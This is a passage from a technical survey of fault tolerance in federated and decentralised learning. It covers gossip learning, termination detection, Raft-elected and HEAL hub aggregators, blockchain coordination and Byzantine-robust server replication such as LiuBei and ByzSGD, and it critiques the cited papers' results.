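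In the crash test, the 30% of peers with the highest accuracy failed simultaneously and permanently while the models were still improving. When all peers had similar data, the crash had almost no effect because the survivors' data was equivalent to that of the failed peers. The table shows the new rule's lead over PTGL after the crash when the data was highly non-i.i.d. A negative number means PTGL did better.

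| Network | Digits | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Every peer connected to every other | +5.41 points | +5.53 points |
| 20 random neighbours per peer | −6.38 points | −3.02 points |

In the fully connected network, the new rule lost less than two points of accuracy after the crash, a good result given that the system had lost its 30 best models and all their data. But the ranking reversed when each peer had only 20 neighbours, and sending a random part of the model did better still. A designer who expects crashes therefore needs to know how the peers are connected before choosing a rule.

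In the fully connected network, PTGL's surviving peers surprisingly finished 5.6 points higher on digits and 7.2 higher on activities after the crash than they did when no peers crashed. Mathieu and colleagues suggest that the most accurate peers had been biasing the others towards their own data, so removing them reduced the bias. They don't consider this explanation confirmed, because they saw the pattern with only "a single failure mode" and a single state-of-the-art baseline. To check it, researchers would have to follow individual peers before and after the crash.

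The same limitation makes the results less useful for choosing a protocol, because real crashes are more likely to hit random peers, or all the peers in one building, than the 30 most accurate. The simulated network also never lost a message. Mathieu and colleagues adapted PTGL to run in synchronised rounds and didn't check this version against the original, so its scores are reliable only for comparisons within their simulator.

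### Deciding when training has ended

A central server can end training by not starting another round. Gossip peers have no such signal, and Ormándi and colleagues let their protocol run indefinitely. If each peer decides for itself when to stop, some may stop too early and leave the others with fewer partners. The remaining peers may also mistake a peer that has finished for one that has crashed.

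*Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Distributed Asynchronous Federated Learning with Adaptive Termination Detection* (Akkinepally, Piduguralla and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol with no server. It isn't gossip in the strict sense, because every client sends its model to all the others. In each round, a client trains, broadcasts its model, waits for a fixed time and then averages the models that have arrived. It marks any client it hasn't heard from as crashed, but counts that client as alive again if a message from it arrives later.

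After a minimum number of rounds, each client starts checking whether training has settled. It counts a round as stable if the average model has changed by less than a set threshold and it has detected no new crash. (The printed pseudocode reverses the comparison, so that large changes count as stable, but the explanation in the text is clear.) After enough stable rounds in a row, the client broadcasts its model with a termination flag.

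Suppose the protocol requires three stable rounds. A client sees small changes in rounds 20 and 21, but another client crashes in round 22, so the count returns to zero. The reset gives the remaining clients time to adjust to the loss of one model from the average. If rounds 23, 24 and 25 are stable, the first client sends the flag.

Every client that receives the flag sends out its own model with the flag attached before it stops. A client that was briefly disconnected when the first signal went out can therefore still learn from the others that training is over. The flag also shows that a client has finished rather than crashed.

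Akkinepally and colleagues tested the protocol with 4 to 12 clients on three machines. The clients trained on non-i.i.d. data to sort small colour photographs into ten categories. A client training alone on its share of the data reached an average accuracy of 26.23%. Ten clients training together without crashes reached 67.47% after 80 rounds, close to the 70.82% that a single client reached with the full dataset.

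When a third of the clients crashed during training, accuracy was similar to that of a crash-free run with only the remaining two thirds. Accuracy fell gradually as more clients crashed. Even when all but one crashed, the last client did better than one that had always trained alone because, as in the example with four peers, its model included what it had learned from the others before they crashed.

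The experiments report accuracy and running time, but not how often clients stopped too soon. One client's decision is enough to end training for everyone, so a poorly chosen threshold could make every client stop too soon. A Byzantine client could send the flag in the first round, and Akkinepally and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. If a network fault split the clients into two groups, each group would mark the other as crashed, wait for enough stable rounds and finish with its own model.

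Broadcasting to everyone also becomes impractical in a large network. Twelve clients send 132 models per round, but 1,000 clients would send 999,000. With ordinary gossip, those 1,000 clients would send only 1,000 models. The termination flag could easily spread by gossip. Deciding when to send it would be harder, because a gossip peer receives only a few of the other models, which is not enough to determine whether the whole network has settled.

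### Choosing the final model

The peers still hold different models after training ends. In one run of the cancer experiment by Ozturk and colleagues, the six models in the ring disagreed on 38.7% of the test images after the first round and on 16.1% after the fifth. A patient's result could therefore depend on which participant's model a hospital used.

For some applications, each peer can use its own model. Ormándi and colleagues intended this from the start, since it lets a peer make predictions without contacting anyone. A peer can also keep the last ten models it has produced and combine their predictions by vote, which requires no extra communication. But an organisation that needs one approved model has to average the peers' models or choose one of them. Ozturk and colleagues averaged all six models for their evaluation, and their gossip scores are for that average, so a real network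 would need some way to produce it.

Averaging all participants' models once at the end of training can greatly improve accuracy. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning*, trained image classifiers on 32 participants with highly non-i.i.d. data. In each round, a participant had a 20% chance of exchanging models with a random peer. The individual models were hardly better than models trained with no communication, but averaging them once at the end brought accuracy close to that of federated learning. The occasional exchanges were essential, because averaging models that had never communicated produced a useless result.

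This makes training more vulnerable to failures near its end. If a peer crashes just before the final average, its latest work is lost, and the usual methods of averaging across all machines at once can stall if one machine stops. Zhu and colleagues found that several rounds of gossip can approximate the final average, which would avoid needing every peer at the same moment.

Someone also has to decide which round produced the best model. In the cancer experiment, the ring's AUROC on validation data peaked in round 4 and fell slightly in round 5, even though the models had become more alike. A stopping rule based only on how much the models change would not detect this drop. The researchers used a shared set of validation images to choose the round, but peers that keep their data private may not have one.

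### Admitting peers and filtering their updates

A new peer can start learning almost immediately. Its model has an age of zero, so under the merging formula it adopts the first trained model it receives. But it needs the address of at least one current peer to join. If the operator publishes these addresses only on a single website, a failure of that website would prevent new peers from joining, although existing peers would continue training.

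Deciding who may join is harder. In an open network, an attacker can join under hundreds of names and fill the other peers' address lists with them, so that peers choosing a random partner often pick the attacker. A group of hospitals can prevent this by accepting only members on an agreed list, but someone has to maintain the list and remove members who leave.

Every peer also has to protect itself against Byzantine updates, and the ages that make merging work well are easy to exploit. Suppose an honest model has an age of 1,000 and an attacker sends a harmful one with a false age of 1,000,000. The receiver gives the attacker's model 99.9% of the weight. It also adopts the false age, so other peers will give the harmful model too much weight when the receiver passes it on. In the 2019 study, the learning rate is inversely proportional to the age, so the receiver would then learn from its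 own data 1,000 times more slowly. Peers could reject implausible ages, but an attacker could still send a harmful model with a believable one.

Peers could use a robust aggregation rule such as Krum, but they would first have to collect several models to compare. Krum tolerates up to eight Byzantine models out of 20. In a large network where a fifth of the peers are Byzantine, a peer with 20 random neighbours has four Byzantine ones on average. But about 1% of peers would have nine or more by chance, which is too many for Krum. These peers could accept harmful models and pass them on to honest neighbours.

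Gossip also worsens Krum's difficulty with unusual but honest updates, because peers start each step from different models, whereas Krum's workers all start from the same one. Collecting and comparing models at every peer also adds a lot of communication, and Byzantine-resilient peer-to-peer training scales poorly.

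## Raft on Flower, and HEAL: electing a replacement aggregator

Gossip learning survives the loss of any peer, but it leaves the network with many slightly different models. Participants can instead keep an aggregator and choose a new one from among themselves when it crashes. Dautov and Husom (2024), in *Raft Protocol for Fault Tolerance and Self-Recovery in Federated Learning*, added this ability to Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning. Their nodes use the agreement protocol Raft to elect the replacement by majority vote. In *HEAL*, the best-connected peers gradually become aggregators, known as hubs, without a vote. Requiring a majority prevents a divided network from training two competing models, but the election fails when too few nodes are left to form one. HEAL's method can work after half the nodes have crashed, but it lacks this safeguard against competing models.

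### How Raft chooses a leader

Raft keeps a numbered list of entries, called the log, on every node. One node, the leader, adds new entries and copies them to the other nodes, called followers. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft as a simpler alternative to Paxos, the dominant protocol at the time.

Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader. The leader sends regular heartbeats to its followers. A follower that receives no heartbeat within a random timeout, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, becomes a candidate. It raises the term number by one, votes for itself and requests votes from the other nodes. Each node can vote for only one candidate per term, and a candidate needs votes from more than half of all nodes, with crashed nodes counted in the total. If a split vote leaves no winner, each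 candidate waits for a new random time and tries again.

Raft treats an entry as committed once the leader has copied it to a majority of the nodes. Voters reject any candidate whose log is less up to date than their own. Since any two majorities overlap, a candidate that lacks the latest committed entry can't win. Nodes save their term, vote and log to disk before replying, so a node that restarts can't vote twice in the same term.

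The term numbers also handle a leader that was slow rather than dead. Nodes reject messages from an earlier term, and a leader that receives a message from a later term becomes a follower.

### Two crashes, then a third

Suppose nodes A to E train a model together, and the aggregator adds the new model to the Raft log after every round. A is the leader in term 1. It finishes round 40 and copies the model to B and C. Three of the five nodes now hold the model, so it is committed. A then crashes before copying the model to D and E.

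D's waiting time runs out first, so D starts term 2. E votes for D, but B and C refuse because D's log ends at round 39, leaving D with two of the three votes it needs. B then starts term 3, wins the votes of C, D and E, sends them any entries they lack, and begins round 41 from the model that A had committed.

If B crashes during round 41, the remaining three nodes are just enough for a majority. They can elect another leader, which repeats the round. After a third crash, only two nodes remain. Neither can win an election, so training stops, even though both may hold the latest model. Training can resume when any crashed node restarts with its saved log.

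This limit applies to crashes that happen close together, because Raft lets nodes change the list of members. If C, D and E agree to remove A and B after the second crash, the group has three members and needs only two votes, so it can survive one more crash. But a majority of the old list has to approve the change. Two survivors out of five can't remove the other three, which may still be running but cut off by a broken network link.

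The aggregator should also wait until a model is committed before sending it to clients for training. Suppose A finishes round 41, copies the model only to B, sends it to clients and crashes. C could win the next election with votes from D and E, repeat round 41 and overwrite B's copy. Clients would then receive two results for the same round. This does little harm in ordinary training, but if the models contain noise added for privacy, the extra release weakens the privacy guarantee.

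### Replicating the model through Flower

The idea of electing an aggregator with Raft is older than the Flower extension. *Federated Learning using Peer-to-peer Network for Decentralized Orchestration of Model Weights* (2021) proposed an aggregator that holds the role for a limited time. Dautov and Husom built a working system that also copies the training state to every node.

Flower normally has one program for the server and another for the clients. In the extended version, all nodes run the same program, and the election determines each node's role. A new aggregator loads the last committed model and starts the next round.

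Dautov and Husom measured the time needed to elect a new aggregator and the extra traffic, which grew, as expected, with the number of nodes. By a rough estimate, copying the model to the followers might add 50% to the traffic of an ordinary round. With five nodes and a 5 MB model, an ordinary round sends four models out and four back, or 40 MB, and copying the result to four followers adds 20 MB. With 100 nodes the proportion is the same, but the extra traffic is 495 MB per round, all of it through the aggregator's connection.

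Replicating less data would avoid most of this overhead. Ongaro and Ousterhout note that large systems with one leader typically use a separate replicated state machine just to manage elections and store essential settings. A federated system could similarly log only the round number and a fingerprint of the model, and store the model itself on two or three other machines. It would then need at least one of those copies to survive.

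Without an extension like this one, the operator of a Flower server has to add code that reloads a saved model after a crash. Version 2.1 of NVIDIA FLARE, another open-source framework, introduced standby servers and a service called the Overseer that tells clients which server is active. This is ordinary failover between servers the operator provides. It suits hospitals that can run two reliable machines, but it doesn't turn a client into a server.

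### Choosing a well-connected aggregator

Raft's random waiting times can make any node with an up-to-date log the aggregator, even one with a very slow connection. A follow-up paper, *Latency-Aware Node Selection in Federated Learning* (Dautov and Husom, 2024), lets the nodes choose the aggregator by network delay instead. Each node regularly measures the round-trip time of a short message to every other node. Raft keeps a table of these times identical on all nodes, so they all make the same choice.

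They demonstrated the method on four Raspberry Pi boards, which are small, cheap computers. The table shows each board's average delay and its role.

| Node | First round | Next round |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | 245 ms, aggregator | 249 ms, not selected |
| N2 | 108 ms, client | 119 ms, aggregator |
| N3 | 110 ms, client | 120 ms, client |
| N4 | 125 ms, not selected | 123 ms, client |

N1's average was above 200 ms, so the aggregator role moved to N2, which loaded the replicated model and continued. The system reassigns the role only when the current aggregator has become too slow. If the role always went to the node with the lowest average, it might keep moving between N2 and N3, which are almost equally fast.

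The demonstration doesn't show recovery from a crash, because N1 was still running when it lost the role. It does show a disadvantage of selecting clients by delay. N1 contributed no update to the second round, and if its connection stays slow, the model may never learn from its data. When the data are non-i.i.d., losing N1's data may outweigh the benefit of a faster round.

*Controlled Self-Recovery of the Aggregator in Federated Learning Using RAFT Protocol* (2025) extends the criteria for choosing a replacement aggregator to several properties of the nodes and their surroundings. This is sensible because a node with a fast connection may have too little memory or a nearly empty battery. Replication traffic still grows with the number of nodes.

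### Two-layer Raft

Yahata, Sugiura and Matsutani, in *A Scalable Secure Fault Tolerant Aggregation for P2P Federated Learning* (2024), divide the nodes into subgroups and run Raft at two levels. Each subgroup elects a leader, and the subgroup leaders elect one of themselves as top leader. The members of a subgroup average their models by exchanging random pieces of them, so that no node should see another's complete model. The top leader then combines the subgroups' averages with Federated Averaging.

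If a subgroup leader crashes, the rest of the subgroup elects a new one, which joins the upper group. If the top leader crashes, two elections are needed, because that node also led a subgroup. Yahata and colleagues simulated five subgroups of five nodes on one computer, with a network delay of 15 ms, and ran each test 1,000 times. The table gives the average time from the crash to each stage of recovery.

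| Waiting time before an election | New subgroup leader elected | New leader has joined the upper group | Full recovery after the top leader crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–100 ms | 214 ms | 337 ms | 432 ms |
| 100–200 ms | 401 ms | 527 ms | 641 ms |
| 150–300 ms | 581 ms | 725 ms | 856 ms |
| 200–400 ms | 749 ms | 915 ms | 1,074 ms |

Even the slowest recovery takes about a second, which is negligible when a round lasts minutes. But with waiting times of only 12–24 ms, the nodes kept holding new elections because they treated ordinary delays as crashes. A network with delays like N1's would probably need much longer waiting times than any in the table. Yahata and colleagues timed the elections separately from training, so the figures don't include the time needed to restart an interrupted round.

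Their main result is that, with 30 nodes, splitting private averaging into subgroups reduces communication 10.36-fold. A single group, in which every node exchanges data with every other, sends 69.64 gigabits per round, while subgroups of three, each able to finish with two members, send 6.72. The reduction comes from the smaller groups, not from Raft. Private averaging in subgroups still sends almost three times as much data as ordinary Federated Averaging, which would send 2.32 gigabits by the same formulas.

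Privacy may also be weaker than intended. In the printed algorithm, each piece is the whole model multiplied by a random number. A node that receives one piece can therefore work out the relative sizes of all the parameters, though not their values. Splitting each parameter with its own random numbers would fix this.

Raft adds little traffic in this design because its log contains only the addresses and identifiers of the upper group. The model isn't in the log, so a new leader has to continue from the one it received in the last round. If the top leader crashes while sending out a model, some nodes will have the new version and others the old one, with no committed copy to show which is correct. Dautov and Husom's system avoids this problem by sending more data.

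Dividing the nodes also changes which crashes the system can survive. One Raft group of 25 nodes can lose any 12. With five subgroups of five, the system can lose ten followers, two from each subgroup, but the simultaneous loss of three subgroup leaders leaves the upper group without a majority. The subgroups can still elect new leaders, but these can't join the upper group until it has a leader again. (The limits printed in the paper are slightly different, but these follow from Raft's majority rule.)

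Crashes spread over a long period can cause the same problem. Each replacement leader enlarges the upper group, and Yahata and colleagues note that the required majority grows with it. Suppose the crashed leaders never return and nobody removes them from the list. After three replacements, the upper group has eight listed members, five of them working. A fourth crash leaves four, one short of a majority, and the system stops. Regularly removing crashed members would prevent this.

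### Elections by smart contract

A permissioned blockchain is a shared record that only approved machines maintain. It can run smart contracts, programs that these machines all execute on the same inputs, much as in state machine replication. In *Decentralized coordination for resilient federated learning*, Ferretti, Cassano and colleagues (2025) use a smart contract to track failures, choose one client as the aggregator and move the role to another client when necessary. They compare three election policies, and their design rewards participants for following the protocol.

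The models are too large to store efficiently on the blockchain, so the system keeps them in IPFS, a peer-to-peer storage network. The contract stores a short fingerprint of each model, so a new aggregator can check that the copy it downloads is unchanged. The fingerprint can't restore a lost model, so IPFS must still have a copy.

Ferretti and colleagues say the contract avoids distributed algorithms that need many messages. This is true for the clients, but the machines running the blockchain still have to exchange messages to agree on the record. The arrangement makes most sense when a group already has a few reliable machines to run the blockchain and its clients are much less reliable.

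Some blockchain designs keep the aggregator. In *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026), a coordinator combines the updates, and a smart contract records which ones it accepted so that others can check its decisions. A test with 200 clients and 12 rounds required 5,026 blockchain transactions. The failure tests covered missing clients, invalid updates and unavailable files, but not the loss of the coordinator. If the coordinator crashed, the record would show where training had stopped, but training would not produce a new model.

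### How hubs emerge in HEAL

HEAL relies on Elevator, a protocol for creating hubs without a central directory, which Legheraba, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues described in *Emergent Peer-to-Peer Multi-Hub Topology* (2024). Each node keeps a short list of other nodes' addresses, 20 by default. In every cycle, it collects its neighbours' lists and counts how often each address appears. It keeps the most frequent addresses as its hubs and fills the rest of its list with random ones.

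Suppose a node has three neighbours, whose lists are (X, Y, Q), (X, Y, R) and (X, S, T). X appears three times and Y twice, so if the network uses two hubs, the node keeps X and Y. Its own list then adds to the counts for X and Y when other nodes tally their neighbours' lists. A small early lead therefore grows quickly, and within about four cycles all the nodes have the same hubs. The counts don't depend on a node's speed or memory, so a hub could be one of the weakest machines in the network.

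The simulations of Elevator used 1,000 nodes and ten hubs. After half the nodes crashed at once, the surviving 500 again had ten hubs, each connected to all the others. When only the ten hubs crashed, ten new ones took their place. The network also kept ten hubs while 10% of the nodes left and were replaced in every cycle, a rate that replaces about 90% of the original nodes in 22 cycles. These results are strong, but they concern the connections between nodes rather than training.

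HEAL adds the training. In each cycle:

1. Every client trains its model and sends it to one or more randomly chosen hubs.
2. Each hub collects models for a fixed time, averages them and sends the average to the other hubs.
3. Each hub averages the hubs' results and returns the global model to its clients.

If one hub crashes, the others take over its work. If all the hubs crash, aggregation stops until replacements appear, which typically takes no more than two cycles. Each new hub already has the copy of the model it received as a client, so it doesn't need to recover the model from the old hubs.

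The algorithm gives each hub's average equal weight, however many clients the hub has. If one hub has a single client that returns 1 and another has three clients that each return 3, the global model is 2 instead of 2.5. Hubs could avoid this by also sending their number of training examples, as Tol-FL's cluster heads do. The printed algorithm also makes each hub wait for a result from every other hub, with no time limit. If a hub crashed after collecting its clients' models, the others would wait indefinitely, so a real system would need a time limit at this step.

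Hubs also don't train on their own data. In a network of 100 nodes with five hubs, 95 contribute data. If all five hubs crash, five of the remaining nodes replace them, leaving 90 that contribute data. This loss of data is small unless one of the new hubs holds unusual data.

### Reading HEAL's results

The training simulations used 100 nodes and five hubs for two tasks, recognising handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and detecting spam (the Spambase dataset). In the crash tests, which used MNIST, either one hub or all five failed in round 10 of 200. *HEAL* reports no significant effect on accuracy in either case.

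A crash in round 10 is a fairly easy test of final accuracy, since there is little progress to lose and plenty of time to catch up. The test does show that training can continue after every aggregator has disappeared, which ordinary federated learning can't do without outside help. The paper's conclusion puts accuracy after failures at "at most" 98% of the normal level. This is probably an error for "at least", because the text elsewhere describes almost no loss.

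The next table shows accuracy after 1,000 cycles without failures, averaged over five runs. In Epidemic Learning, each node sends its model to all its neighbours in every cycle.

| Method | MNIST | Spambase |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | 0.9742 | 0.9087 |
| HEAL | 0.9687 | 0.9001 |
| Epidemic Learning | 0.9111 | 0.9548 |
| Gossip learning | 0.7098 | 0.8322 |

The paper concludes that HEAL's accuracy on MNIST is "136% higher" than gossip learning's, but the accuracy is 1.36 times as high, or 36% higher. The advantage over Epidemic Learning is about 6%, not 106%. On Spambase, HEAL is less accurate than Epidemic Learning and ranks sixth of the eight methods tested, so the general claim that HEAL outperforms both gossip and Epidemic Learning is too broad.

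The comparison with gossip is also uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent scores. The text puts gossip-based approaches at about 0.91 on MNIST, but the table lists 0.7098. If 0.91 is correct, HEAL's advantage is only about 6%. The text also describes HEAL as better than federated learning on MNIST, while the table shows it slightly behind. HEAL still appears to come close to federated learning without relying on a fixed server, whichever gossip score is correct.

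A method that needs fewer cycles can still send more data. With five hubs and one hub per client, HEAL took 76 cycles to reach an accuracy of 0.95 on MNIST and sent 210 models per cycle, or about 16,000 in total. With seven hubs and three hubs per client, it took only 33 cycles but sent 600 models per cycle, or 19,800 in total. The second arrangement is faster if the network can carry the traffic.

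### Majorities, divided networks and the aggregator's workload

Raft and HEAL behave most differently when a network splits. Suppose a broken link separates A and B from C, D and E, and A is the Raft leader. A can't commit a new model with only two of the five nodes. The other three elect their own leader and continue. When the link recovers, A receives the later term number and becomes a follower. Training lacks the data on A and B during the split, but there is only one committed model.

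If a HEAL network splits in two, the nodes in each half see what looks like a crash of the other half. HEAL's tests don't cover a split, but the Elevator tests suggest that both halves would quickly promote enough hubs to continue, and each would then train its own model. The nodes might also drop all the addresses from the other half, and the halves would then need outside help to reconnect.

The better choice depends on how the operator will use the model. Hospitals that need one approved version should probably accept a pause. Two imperfect models may be more useful than none for sensors that would otherwise do nothing until someone repaired the link. *Totoro+* falls between the two approaches, since it keeps one master per application but replaces it without a majority vote.

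An elected aggregator must also be able to handle the workload. The estimates below assume 100 nodes, a 5 MB model, every client taking part in every round, and HEAL's clients spread evenly over five hubs. They leave out small messages such as heartbeats.

| Design | Models sent per round | Data through each aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed aggregator | 198 | 990 MB |
| Raft, with the model copied to every node | 297 | 1,485 MB |
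| Raft, with the model copied to four other nodes | 202 | 1,010 MB |
| HEAL | 210 | 230 MB |

At 10 MB per second, the Raft aggregator that copies the model to every node would need about two and a half minutes per round for these transfers, while a HEAL hub would need 23 seconds. HEAL is therefore the better fit for networks of only small devices. The Raspberry Pi demonstration shows that a small board can aggregate for a few others, but not for 99. Phones would have further difficulties because they run on batteries and many mobile networks block incoming connections.

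Limiting Raft to five of the strongest nodes reduces the work of replication, and the group could still elect a leader if any two of them failed. The other 95 would train but not vote. This resembles Meta's *Papaya*, where the servers, not the phones, elect a new Coordinator. But if three of the five failed, the group would lose its majority even if all the other nodes still worked, so the five shouldn't share a building or a power supply.

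### When the new aggregator is dishonest

Raft and HEAL both assume that nodes may crash but otherwise follow the protocol. A Byzantine node that wins a Raft election can add any model to the log, and the other nodes will copy it. Even without winning, it can disrupt training by repeatedly announcing a higher term number, which forces each new leader to step down.

HEAL's method of choosing hubs is easy to manipulate. In *LIFT*, Legheraba, Rachdi and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which Byzantine nodes answer every request with lists of one another's addresses. Honest nodes then count those addresses more often and choose the attackers as hubs. With this attack, 2% of the nodes (20 in a network of 1,000) were enough to take every hub position. According to the paper, such hubs could hijack HEAL by sending out false models.

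LIFT, the proposed defence, lets Elevator choose its hubs and then replaces them. The honest nodes all combine the hubs' identifiers into the same starting value for a random number generator, so they draw the same new hubs. Attackers can't choose their identifiers, so each node should have an equal chance of being drawn. In simulations, LIFT withstood up to 10% Byzantine nodes.

The printed algorithm would need changes before real use. It draws nodes from a numbered list of the whole network and checks whether each one is running, but an Elevator node has only about 20 addresses. The abstract calls the random number generator cryptographically secure, but the text identifies it as Java's default generator, which is predictable. Attackers who hold all the original hub positions might therefore test different combinations of their own nodes in advance and use one that leads to a favourable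 draw.

A fair draw can also select a Byzantine hub. If 10% of the nodes are Byzantine and HEAL draws five hubs at random, the chance of at least one Byzantine hub is about 41%. One is enough to corrupt the model, because the hubs combine their results with a plain average.

Moving the aggregator role between clients also changes who can read their updates. A hospital may have agreed to send its updates to a university's server, but not to a competing hospital that is later elected aggregator. In both the Flower extension and HEAL, the aggregator receives individual clients' models, which can reveal information about the training data. Members of a federation therefore need to agree in advance which nodes may become aggregators, even if they expect every node to be honest.

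## LiuBei and Garfield: replicating the server against Byzantine faults

Electing a new aggregator fixes a crash, but if the new aggregator is Byzantine, every client receives whatever model it sends. Researchers at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, have tried to remove this danger by running several servers, so that training succeeds even if some of them send false models. LiuBei is one of their training algorithms, and Garfield is a software library for building and measuring such systems. Their experiments show that the approach works in a data centre and that most of its overhead comes from sending every update several times. It suits federated learning less well, because the proofs assume that every client's data follow the same distribution.

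A Byzantine server can do more harm than a Byzantine client, because it can ignore the aggregation rule that limits each client's influence. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) point out in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* that such a server "can write whatever it wants to the final model". It needs no accomplices and no knowledge of the honest updates. In a 3,000-round training run, it can behave correctly and pass every check until the last round, then replace the model.

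### The case against an ordinary replicated state machine

The footnote in the Krum paper recommended state machine replication to protect the server. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, two of that paper's four authors, rejected the idea two years later. With Guirguis, they introduced LiuBei as an alternative in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019). They objected that replicas have to agree on their inputs before every update, which takes extra rounds of messages that can be as large as the model. The largest model in their experiments has about 63 million parameters and takes up 239 MB. They also objected that replicated workers would have to share the same data.

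Only the workers hold training data, so replicating the server across several machines, as LiuBei does, doesn't require a hospital to move its records.

The point about messages is stronger, but it depends on how the replicas reach agreement. LiuBei also requires each worker to send its gradient to every server. Replicas that already have the gradients could agree on short fingerprints of them, and forward a full gradient only when a worker had sent it to some replicas and not others. The extra rounds of agreement would still add a delay, which matters when a training step takes a second or two, but much less when a federated round takes several minutes. The EPFL group compared its systems with ordinary training, with each other and with a crash-tolerant server, but not with a Byzantine replicated state machine, so the size of the saving is unknown.

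El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue, more fundamentally, that training doesn't need the identical replicas that state machine replication maintains. Two correct servers with slightly different models can both reach a good result, as long as the difference stays small. Exact agreement is also harder to achieve. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee it in a network with unlimited delays if even one machine may crash. Practical protocols get around this with timeouts or randomness, whereas the EPFL algorithms only require the models to be close together.

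### GuanYu and ByzSGD

The group's first algorithm of this kind was GuanYu, in May 2019, followed by LiuBei in November. In June 2020 the researchers merged the two into ByzSGD, which has one version for networks with unpredictable delays and another, based on LiuBei, for networks with an upper limit on delays. El-Mhamdi and colleagues added a note that the LiuBei preprint "will be retracted", evidently because the merged paper now contained the work.

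In the version for unpredictable delays, each training step works as follows:

1. Every server sends its model to every worker.
2. Each worker takes the median of the models it receives, one parameter at a time, and computes a gradient for that median model.
3. Each worker sends its gradient to every server.
4. Each server combines the gradients with a robust rule and updates its own model.

Every T steps (T = 333 in the experiments), the servers also exchange models with each other and adopt the median. GuanYu's servers exchanged models at every step, which added a third round of communication to each one.

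The rule for combining gradients is Minimum-Diameter Averaging (MDA). Unlike Krum, it examines every group of n − f gradients, then averages the group whose two most distant members are closest together. With 20 workers, eight of them possibly Byzantine, a server can handle the 125,970 groups, but the method would not work for hundreds of workers.

In return, MDA tolerates much noisier gradients. With seven workers, two of them Byzantine, the condition in the ByzSGD paper allows a typical error of up to 125% of the gradient's length, compared with about 14% for Krum. MDA can also tolerate three Byzantine workers out of seven, while Krum needs nine workers to tolerate three.

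Taking the median keeps the correct servers' models close together. Suppose one of five servers is Byzantine and the other four hold 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. Each server waits for four models, including its own, because the fifth may never arrive. The Byzantine server sends −100 to the server with 1.0, which might collect −100, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, with a median of 1.1. It sends 100 to the server with 1.6, which might collect 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 100, with a median of 1.5. Even in this worst case, the gap between the two servers shrinks from 0.6 to 0.4.

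An exchange does not always shrink the gap between the correct servers' models. If two correct servers hold 0 and the other two hold 1, false messages and delays can leave those values unchanged. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that an exchange never increases the total spread of the correct models, and that it reduces the spread on average if every pattern of message delivery has some chance of occurring. The training steps between exchanges push the models apart again, but these steps get smaller as the learning rate falls, so the models eventually come together.

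By their main theorem, the gradient then shrinks to zero, so training reaches a solution. But one of the theorem's assumptions is that the gradient stays above a threshold that depends partly on the noise, so the theorem supports steady progress only until the gradient falls to about that threshold. This guarantee is much like Krum's, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that MDA reaches only a region around a good solution.

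### How many machines each design needs

With unpredictable delays, ByzSGD needs at least 3f + 1 workers to tolerate f Byzantine workers, and at least 3f + 2 servers to tolerate f Byzantine servers. With n servers, a machine can't safely wait for more than n − f models, since the other f servers may stay silent. It needs 2f + 2 models, one more than a correct majority requires. Without the extra model, a machine tolerating one Byzantine server could receive 1.0, 1.4 and a false 100, whose median is 1.4, the highest correct value. An attacker could then hold some servers at the top of the range of correct values and others at the bottom.

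In the journal version, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) keep these limits but call them "asymptotically optimal" instead of optimal. The new wording is more accurate because 3f + 2 is one server more than the usual 3f + 1. The extra server is negligible when there are hundreds, though noticeable when there are only five.

If the network has an upper limit on delays, 2f + 1 workers are enough. LiuBei originally needed only 3f + 1 servers in such a network, but the merged paper requires 3f + 2 here too. The table shows the requirements for tolerating three Byzantine workers and one Byzantine server. Each message carries a whole gradient or model, and the totals exclude the periodic exchanges and any repeated downloads. The first row, included for comparison, assumes an honest server.

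| Design | Workers | Servers | Messages per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA on one trusted server | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| LiuBei | 7 | 4 | 35 |
| ByzSGD, limited delays | 7 | 5 | 42 |
| ByzSGD, unpredictable delays | 10 | 5 | 100 |

LiuBei sends far fewer messages than the last design because its workers usually download one model per step instead of one from every server.

### How a LiuBei worker checks a model

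While the servers combine the gradients, each worker predicts the next model by applying its own gradient to its current model. It then downloads a model from one server and computes a gradient for it. Each worker rotates through the servers from a random starting point, so the workers don't all contact the same server at once. The worker keeps the downloaded model only if it passes two filters.

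The Lipschitz filter is based on the assumption that a gradient changes gradually as the parameters change, a property called Lipschitz continuity. The worker calculates

$$k = \frac{\lVert g_{t+1} - g_t \rVert}{\lVert \theta^{\text{local}}_{t+1} - \theta_t \rVert}$$

Here $g_t$ is the worker's previous gradient, $g_{t+1}$ is its gradient for the downloaded model, $\theta_t$ is its current model and $\theta^{\text{local}}_{t+1}$ is its prediction. A model far from the prediction usually gives a large k. With four servers, one of which may be Byzantine, the worker accepts a model only if k is at or below the 75th percentile of all earlier k values.

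The distance filter compares the downloaded model with the prediction directly. The distance between them must be less than

$$\gamma \lVert g \rVert \left( \frac{(3T+2)(n_w - f_w)}{4 f_w} + 2\big((t-1) \bmod T\big) \right)$$

where $n_w$ is the number of workers, $f_w$ is the number that may be Byzantine, and $\gamma$ and $g$ are the learning rate and the worker's gradient at the last exchange between servers. (The printed subscripts can refer to steps that haven't happened yet, so this is the most plausible reading.) The quantity $\gamma \lVert g \rVert$ is the length of one ordinary training step. The limit rises between exchanges because the correct servers' models drift apart.

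If a model fails either filter, the worker discards it and tries the next server. Every T steps, the servers send each other their models. For each parameter, each server finds the median across the models, then averages the n − f values closest to it. The workers then download all the servers' models and combine them the same way.

### Seven workers and four servers

El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate LiuBei with seven workers, three of them Byzantine, and four servers, one of them Byzantine. This is the smallest system that meets the algorithm's original conditions with that many Byzantine workers and servers.

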